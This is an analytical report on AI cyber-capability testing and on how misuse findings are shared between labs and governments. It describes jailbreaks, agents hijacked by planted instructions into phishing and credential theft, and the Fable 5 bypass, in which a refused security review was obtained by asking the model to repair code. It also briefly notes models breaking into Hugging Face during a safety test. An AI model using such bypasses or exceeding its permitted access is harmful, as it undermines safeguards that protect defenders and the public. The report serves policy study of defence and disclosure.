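| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even a 78% success rate would be alarming at $168 an attempt.

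The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. The models' cyber safeguards were also off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. The results are evidence of what an attacker could do with stolen weights or a very good jailbreak, but not of how often such a jailbreak would work.

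UK AISI found that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion, since the models had to find their own way through a protected network. It is weaker evidence for the first because it used a single simulated network.

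OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it released the model, so UK AISI's report confirmed an existing decision. This confirmation is useful to outsiders, who otherwise have only the developer's word for how dangerous its model is. Others could also act on the report without OpenAI, and the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure is a problem for anyone who forecasts from proxy models. A developer who had tested only that model would have had a score of zero, which can't be scaled up by a ratio. That score would have been consistent with both a next model that also failed every time and the one that succeeded every time. An easier test might have shown progress earlier, which is a reason for testers to share partial results, such as how far a model got, along with the final score.

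### How long testers get

According to Constantin, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI released the model. The median run took 15.4 hours, so a tester limited to one run at a time could have completed about six in four days. UK AISI completed twelve because it could run several at once, but many testers have more limited access.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testers, and hit the limit before they could finish a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributed these problems to developers granting access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". If he is right, testers who depend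 on a developer for access to its next model also have a reason to soften or delay bad news about the current one.

Good tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, using serious unpublished flaws. Canal thought that doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running models on the test. One developer was unconcerned and told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

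The complaints about time come mainly from unnamed testers, and Axios quoted no developer on how long testing should take. The complaints do not necessarily conflict with the companies' 2025 accounts of continuing access, because those accounts concern two government institutes with formal agreements, which many private evaluators lack. Developers are competing to release first, and each extra week of testing can set them back. They may also have safety reasons for limiting access. A week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Giving more outsiders a model with its safeguards off creates more chances for a similar break-in.

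One proposal is to begin earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a model can already do harm during training or internal tests, so outside testers should not have to wait until just before release. For misuse findings, the practical advantage is that a developer who hears of a problem during training can still retrain the model, whereas one who hears two days before a launch can do little except delay it or add a filter. (A US government order of June 2026 covers early access for federal testers.)

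OpenAI has called for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and for Congress to strengthen CAISI, arguing that no state has the same expertise, resources and access. CAISI is not well placed for that role. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

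The centre's independence is also in question. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Supporters expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Even if nobody altered a finding, other developers and most defenders would not learn of it unless the centre reported to the public as well as to the White House and the model's owner.

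### Chinese models tested without their owners' help

CAISI also has a mandate to evaluate what NIST calls "adversary" systems. It needs no permission to test open-weight models and faces no deadline from their owners, but it can start only once the models are public.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the leading US models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware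 and stole login details.

DeepSeek's models were less capable, too. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. As an invented example, suppose that a US model can solve 60 out of 100 harmful tasks and a DeepSeek model 50, and that each complies at the rate CAISI actually measured. An attacker would get about 5 tasks done with the US model (60 × 0.08) and 47 with the DeepSeek model (50 × 0.94). The real difference is probably smaller, because a patient attacker would try more than one jailbreak, but a somewhat weaker model with poor safeguards can still be more useful to a criminal.

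The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. It responded to a presidential plan that directs CAISI to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it as proof that "American AI dominates". The political purpose affects the choice of comparison, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The US group combined closed models with one open-weight model, gpt-oss, and NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreak figure for the whole group. A separate figure for gpt-oss would be a fairer comparison, since users can run it without a filter, as they can the Chinese models.

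NIST did not mention telling DeepSeek about the results before publication. By then, many copies of its models were outside DeepSeek's control. Downloads from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

CAISI went on to assess other Chinese models. NIST lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June. It also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August, around the time Congress was asking about the missing publications. Either the pause did not extend to Chinese models or it later ended. CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it was behind the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

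How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones matters more to defenders than the ranking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Tests of a closed model can therefore indicate what later open-weight models will be able to do. If the gap stays the same, anyone could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber skills between about mid-March and mid-June 2027, without OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in capability. These dates are therefore a planning assumption, but they give defenders a reason to treat the Zero Energy result as advance notice.

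### Who can act when nobody can recall the model

The developer has its best chance to reduce misuse risk before it publishes the weights. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable, because someone who has the weights may be able to train the missing knowledge back in. Reporting a jailbreak to the owner also helps less once the weights are public, because an attacker can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

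A platform that offers the weights for download can do little about copies people have already saved. A cloud company that runs the model for customers has more control because the requests pass through its computers. It can add the filters the developer left out and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. To do this, it needs to know which types of request get through, which a published average of 94% doesn't show.

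American companies that build products on Chinese models are among those most exposed to agent hijacking. Some may have chosen these models to save money, but in CAISI's 2025 evaluation one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Models and prices in both countries have changed since then.

A company can act on the hijacking results without abandoning the model. It can stop an agent from opening untrusted files, require a person to approve payments and emails, or keep passwords out of the agent's reach. These measures are quicker than replacing the model, and they would also help protect American models, which CAISI found were also hijacked, though less often.

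The US government could also bar Chinese models from federal work, which would protect agencies and their contractors from hijacked agents built on those models. The ban would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model to write malware, because the criminal needs no federal contract or American host. Defenders of likely targets have the most to gain from a finding about that kind of misuse, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI needs the model owner's permission to warn them.

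## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

A government institute can tell two competing companies about the same flaw because it competes with neither. A company that finds a jailbreak for its own model and suspects it also works on a rival's is in a more awkward position, because warning the rival would help a competitor and admit a weakness. The main arrangement for such cases is an agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had signed by 28 March 2025, when the Forum published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

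A single agreement means that the six companies don't have to negotiate separate terms for each of their fifteen pairs. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. Meanwhile, it tried a simpler form of sharing by helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had observed. Those findings were public or about to be, but the agreement also lets members exchange material they would never publish.

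The agreement is voluntary. The Forum says it enables members to share findings but doesn't oblige them to share any particular one. The Forum has explained the terms in announcements, a brief and testimony to Congress, but does not appear to have published the text.

### What members can share and what they can do with it

A finding has to fit one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and members can share who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

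Some observed misuse does not fit neatly into these categories. A criminal who opens an ordinary account and gets help with ransomware has not broken into the model, and may not have needed a jailbreak. The categories also do not clearly cover how often people misuse a model, which a rival using that model as a proxy would need to know for its forecast.

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

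| Permitted use | Invented example, for a jailbreak that a rival has shared |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the group that uses it |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train the next model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if an attacker uses it |
| Model evaluations | Add it to the tests for every new model |
| Safeguards | Train a filter to block it |
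| Safety research | Study why it works on several models |
| Safety guidance development | Revise the internal policy on risky biology questions |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag accounts that send similar prompts |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether it works on products already on sale |

Most of these uses are allowed only for safety or security, so a member that learns what a rival's unreleased model can do is not supposed to use that knowledge to plan its own products. This is hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read about a new capability can't forget it, and the Forum has not described any audits or penalties.

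The Forum has said equally little about how the sharing system works. According to its February 2026 progress update, the "legal and technical infrastructure" supports secure, confidential exchange while protecting intellectual property and keeping members within competition law. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, the Forum's executive director called the arrangement a "side agreement" to which every member is a party (Meserole, 2026). How the system stores and encrypts material, and who can read it, is not public.

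### One jailbreak, from the finder to a rival's filter

Suppose testers at company A find a wording that gets its model to answer dangerous questions about viruses, and company B sells a model with a similar filter. The jailbreak is clearly a vulnerability, so the agreement allows A to share it, but the Forum has not published how severe a vulnerability must be before it expects members to share it, or how soon they should do so. A might reasonably want to repair its own filter first, which would leave B's model exposed until A had finished.

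Somebody then has to prepare the sample. Full details would help B's engineers most, but an account of how the filter failed may reveal A's trade secrets. If A found the jailbreak in a customer's conversation, the prompts may also contain personal information. The Frontier Model Forum says members can share "information and artifacts", so B would probably get more than a summary. The Forum has not explained who decides what to remove, or whether a lawyer has to approve each item. If a lawyer does, the legal review could take longer than the technical work.

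There is also little description of how the transfer works. It is unclear whether A can choose the recipients or the sample goes to all five other members at once, whether the Forum's staff see it, and whether B learns that it came from A. The Forum's reference to "jailbreak repositories" suggests that members exchange whole collections as well as single prompts, but a collection updated once a quarter would do little against an attack already under way.

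Once B has the sample, the agreement allows it to try the jailbreak on its own model, write several hundred variations, and train its filter on them. B would also need to include similar but harmless biology questions, which the agreement also allows, or the filter would start blocking students and doctors. The Forum has not said whether B must test the sample at all, or how soon.

B's results would be useful to A. If some of B's variations get past A's repaired filter, the repair is too narrow. But the Forum has not described how B would reply to A, or whether B could pass the sample to a business that uses B's model with its own filter.

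### The first year's results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. These are requests that could come from a legitimate professional or an attacker, such as a question about how a particular toxin works. The resources include documents on emerging practice for how models should answer, and datasets for testing whether they follow it.

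This may be the most valuable result so far. A jailbreak collection goes out of date as companies repair their models, but every developer has to keep deciding which dual-use questions its models should answer. If the six companies test their models on the same questions, each can find out whether its own are unusually permissive or refuse too much.

In May the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example, and it has not published how many findings members have shared, how many of the six have contributed, how long a finding takes to reach the others, or how many fixes resulted. Outsiders can't tell whether the agreement is in daily use or has produced only a handful of exchanges, which is why outside researchers have called for usage figures.

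The Forum has reasons not to publish a count of reports. A low count might embarrass members, and a high one might alarm the public. Meserole told Congress that sharing channels should focus on "signal rather than volume", and a published count could reward companies for sending trivial reports. These are weaker reasons for withholding the typical delay or the share of findings that led to a repair. OpenAI has published that kind of information about its work with government testers without giving attackers anything useful.

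### A small circle and the companies outside it

The Forum limited the agreement to its members as a first step and kept the subject matter narrow. It argues that this brings together the teams that build the defences and gives them information they can use. With a vague mandate, members might send each other reports that lack context, and an important finding might go unshared because nobody has the job of receiving it.

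A small group is also less likely to leak. If each company that receives a jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 39% with fifty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The 1% is invented, and smaller companies might well be more careful than large ones. But a company has to trust every recipient before it shares a working jailbreak, and trust is easier to build among six companies than among fifty.

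The agreement leaves out developers that are not members of the Forum. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has published guidelines for managing their risks, and that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The law and policy journal Just Security pointed out that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither are any startups or smaller companies. The Chinese developers whose models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss are not members either. The agreement gives members no way to tell these developers about dangerous findings from tests of their models.

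How much a company loses by being outside the agreement depends on its model and on the finding. Releasing open weights does not in itself exclude a company, since OpenAI is a member and released gpt-oss that way. The owner of an open-weight model that is already public can do little with a jailbreak sample. A test dataset or a warning about a new capability would help much more, if it arrived before the next release. A small company that runs a closed model probably loses the most, because it could block a jailbreak within days of hearing about it but is less likely than a large company to have the staff to find it alone.

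Members could reduce this loss without handing working jailbreaks to dozens of companies. They could give outsiders the test datasets, or a description of the type of attack, and keep the exact prompts within the group. Some of the Forum's plans are compatible with this. It intends to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish and to pilot sharing with companies outside the Forum. It plans to start the pilot with other frontier developers, so smaller companies will wait longer.

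The Forum also wants to explore sharing with governments. Many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, and Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. But with separate channels, an agency may hear about the same jailbreak from two companies, or from neither if each assumes the other has reported it. The Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, and it warned in its May brief that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can create a duty to report.

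There is little public evidence that the channel has grown since then. On 10 September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed new briefs on biological tools and on testing models in several languages, but no further update on information sharing and no announcement of a pilot with outsiders. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in November. Members could use such a scale to agree on which jailbreaks to pass on.

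According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those three members also plan to launch a separate standards body for AI safety by early 2027, without government oversight. It isn't clear whether this body would handle misuse findings. If it did, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft might have to join it as well to receive all the findings.

### Competition law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals, and an exchange of information can be evidence of such an agreement. Felstead (2025) examined the risk that courts or regulators would treat safety cooperation between AI labs as a way to restrict output or divide up markets. If two companies each discovered that their next model could help make a pathogen, and agreed to delay both releases by three months, the delay might be what public safety requires, but it would also be an agreement between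 competitors to keep products off the market.

Sharing a jailbreak is much safer legally than sharing findings about capabilities. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break it. The think tank FDD (2026) noted that their statement made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. Findings about capabilities can easily fall under that exception. If a company warns that its next model can break into well-defended networks, rivals learn what it is about to sell, and perhaps when.

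The problem has already come up with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but it can transfer dangerous capabilities without the stronger model's safeguards. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (April 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation attempts. The three were unsure how much they could legally share, according to Business Today (2026).

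Two months later, Meserole told the House subcommittee that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that members had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The distinction makes legal sense because companies can recognise an attack by exchanging technical signs, but to counter it they might agree to refuse certain customers, which a court could treat as a boycott. For misuse findings, the equivalent would be all six members jointly closing a suspected attacker's accounts.

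Companies can ask the FTC or the Justice Department for an opinion in advance, but Just Security noted that this often takes months, which is too slow when people are already using a jailbreak. Companies could apply general guidance more quickly. The two agencies issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them under President Biden. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). The free-market think tank CEI responded by proposing a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, a set of conditions under which companies would know they were within the law.

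CEI also pointed out that courts usually weigh the benefits of legitimate joint ventures and research collaborations against the harm to competition, rather than treating them as automatically illegal. This suggests that the legal risk of exchanging jailbreaks is modest. The companies may still be cautious, because even a lawsuit they win is expensive. They also have an interest in a broad exemption, which the largest developers could use to coordinate against cheaper rivals. A safe harbour could cover technical details of attacks and safeguards but exclude prices, release dates and joint decisions about customers. This would remove most of the legal uncertainty about sharing jailbreaks, with little risk of such coordination.

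### Liability protection for cyber threat information

Congress has already passed a law like this for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. It also restricts access to the shared information through freedom-of-information requests and limits regulators' use of it, according to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025). These two protections would matter for the Forum's plans to share with governments. Meserole asked for clarity on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies voluntarily give to agencies.

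It is less clear how much of the Forum's agreement the law covers. A jailbreak that attackers use to write malware may well count as an indicator of a cyber threat. One that produces instructions for growing a virus fits less easily, because it involves no attack on a computer network. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange cyber threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add others, for instance on distillation. The Forum has not said whether its members rely on this law or only on their own contract.

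The law has also become unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions tied to government funding. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and four days later President Trump signed a renewal that ran to the end of September, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. A House bill introduced on 8 December would extend the protections until 19 March 2027, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

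Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035, and hope to attach the extension to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked it. He wants to add a provision that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

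Daniel had not seen much change in how companies share cyber threat information since the law first expired, so the lapses seem to have done limited damage to established exchanges. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. If the same is true in AI, the uncertainty would affect the smaller companies that might join the Forum's pilot more than the six members, which already have an agreement and the lawyers to interpret it.

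## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

Amazon and Anthropic had both been part of the Forum's agreement for more than a year when Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards of a new Anthropic model. Amazon could have shared the finding with Anthropic and the other members under the agreement without telling anyone else, but its chief executive also told the US Treasury secretary two days after the model's release. A day later, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users for 19 days.

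Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those filters before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones.

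### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a weaker Anthropic model, open-source software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when asked, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs.

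Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case, Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This sounds worse than what Moussouris described, but it may be the same thing, because a script that tests a repair often has to try the attack that the repair should stop.

The planted flaws are the more informative part of the test because a model can find them only by analysing the code, whereas it may recognise a published flaw from its training data. Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" in its first statement.

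### From Amazon to the White House

It is still unclear when Anthropic first heard of the problem. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, wrote that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but gave no date and did not describe the notice. Three days earlier, in the same magazine, Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, had written that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic certainly had a copy of the report by the evening of Friday 12 June, when it discussed the contents in its statement. Moussouris's account suggests that she also had one before the order. Amazon is the most likely source of Anthropic's copy. Any warning Anthropic got must have been short, since the model had been public for only three days.

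Accounts also differ on how the finding reached the government. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was answering a request for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Both could be true if the request came during the call. Nolan added that Amazon might even have run the tests at the White House's request (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). If so, Amazon had less choice about telling the government than if it had volunteered the finding.

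That night Amazon also gave officials its written report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, so they had the technical details as well as Jassy's spoken warning. Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading developers' models, but the government's order covered only Anthropic's.

Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* went much further, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Moussouris's description of Amazon's report doesn't support this, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Most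 plausibly, several companies raised concerns and one of them supplied a finding. But the other companies remain unnamed, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second jailbreak report, from an individual researcher. An official who didn't ask the callers what they had seen for themselves could easily have thought that all six companies had made independent discoveries when they were only expressing concern.

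### The order of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other officials. A White House official told Politico that the government had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had "proof". According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the government also ran its own tests. The government has not published the results.

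The two sides later gave reporters different versions of the calls that followed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei:

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Hours of calls, starting early on Friday | A request around noon and a call at about 1 p.m. |
| What the government asked | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes |
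| Evidence it gave Anthropic | Not described | No details in the first call, and only a spoken description by the evening |
| Anthropic's answer | Refused to act | Never refused |

The officials' own account does not clearly show that Amodei refused to pull the model. They told Politico that he had asked for more time and information but had not committed to pulling it. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. Officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon may have taken this as a refusal.

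The start of the 90 minutes is also disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts them from the formal order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. But that would make Anthropic three hours late, since it took the models offline at about 10 p.m., and people close to the company consistently say the deadline was given in the first call. If they are right, Anthropic had less than four and a half hours between that call and the order.

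In the order, a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, in a story News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them. Under these rules, giving access to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Axios reported that when Amodei called Lutnick that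 night about this effect, Lutnick replied that it was the goal.

By then Anthropic had a detailed report, a spoken description from officials and a letter that didn't explain the threat. It had to infer that all three concerned the same bypass, and wrote that it had reviewed a report "that we believe is the basis" of the order. Its engineers could use the report to work on a fix, but they couldn't know whether the government had other evidence, such as signs that someone was already using the bypass.

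Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House imposed the controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan, summarising Semafor's reporting, wrote that the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak. That would have been observed misuse, which is far more serious than a demonstration by researchers. Neither account includes any evidence, and Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

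The government was also already considering export controls when it received Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan relayed a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Trust had suffered after Anthropic gave a foreign telecoms company access to Mythos, because officials suspected the company of links to China. Anthropic later revoked the access at the government's request. If the same jailbreak had been found in another company's model, the response might have been limited to a phone call and a fix.

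### Why the government and Amazon acted

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. By that reasoning, even a small gap in Fable 5's filters is serious because of the capabilities they restrict. Anthropic focused on what the gap had let through, which was help with simple flaws. Much of the dispute comes from this difference, and more evidence about the flaws Amazon reported would not have settled it.

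Officials were also angry about Anthropic's response. One person familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. But Anthropic had said publicly that it expected jailbreaks, and it maintains that the government explicitly approved the release. The government had also told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on AI security, according to Fox Business.

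Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told several outlets that governments often ask a large cloud provider about security risks and that the company does not share details of those discussions. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown. It is unclear whether Jassy expected one.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main argument was that Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. By 30 June Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with eight models:

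| Model | Developer | Found the same flaws | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |

If weaker public models give the same answers, the jailbreak adds almost no capability beyond existing tools, even though the filter failed. In a later post, Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before then would have helped attackers a lot, but every security scanner now detects it, so a model that finds it today adds nothing.

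Anthropic used the same comparison to decide what Fable 5's filters should block. The filters are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic would prefer to allow searches for flaws that are easier to find, because defenders need them, but it blocks many of these too as a safety margin. It considered Amazon's bypass to fall within that margin.

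This argument works for the flaws in Amazon's report, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the bypass is. A test that every model passes can't show how much stronger one of them is. As an invented example, suppose that Fable 5 and the best rival each find all 10 of a set of easy flaws. The ratio between them is 1, so the jailbreak appears to add nothing. If Fable 5 then finds 60 of 100 difficult flaws and the rival finds 20, the ratio is 3, and an attacker has a good reason to want the bypass.

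To find out which ratio applies, someone would have to try the bypass on code with flaws that weaker models miss. A request to repair code looks the same whether the flaw is trivial or one only a top expert would notice, so the bypass might work in both cases. But Anthropic's filters also examine the model's answers and might catch the more dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote that the bypass "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but did not say whether it had tried the bypass on harder code.

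The exploit demonstration is also harder to dismiss than the flaws. In its later post, Anthropic classed exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. Yet it described everything Amazon's technique produced as routine defensive work.

Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, since its best models were offline and it had filed to go public. It published neither the prompts nor the success rates, so the statement that models "could" find a flaw would be true whether a model found it once in fifty attempts or every time.

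Moussouris provides some independent support. She was unpaid, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), and thought the same requests would work on every capable model. About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter that named GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi 2.7. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the others were relying on their experience with the models. Their letter is good evidence that less capable models can find ordinary software flaws, but much weaker evidence about what the bypass could get out of Fable 5.

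### What the rival owners knew

Anthropic could run this comparison because it needed only ordinary customer access. That access is suitable for measuring what attackers can already get, but it does not show how closely a rival monitors its users. If OpenAI would soon ban someone who made many such requests, GPT-5.5 would be less useful to an attacker than a few successful tests suggest.

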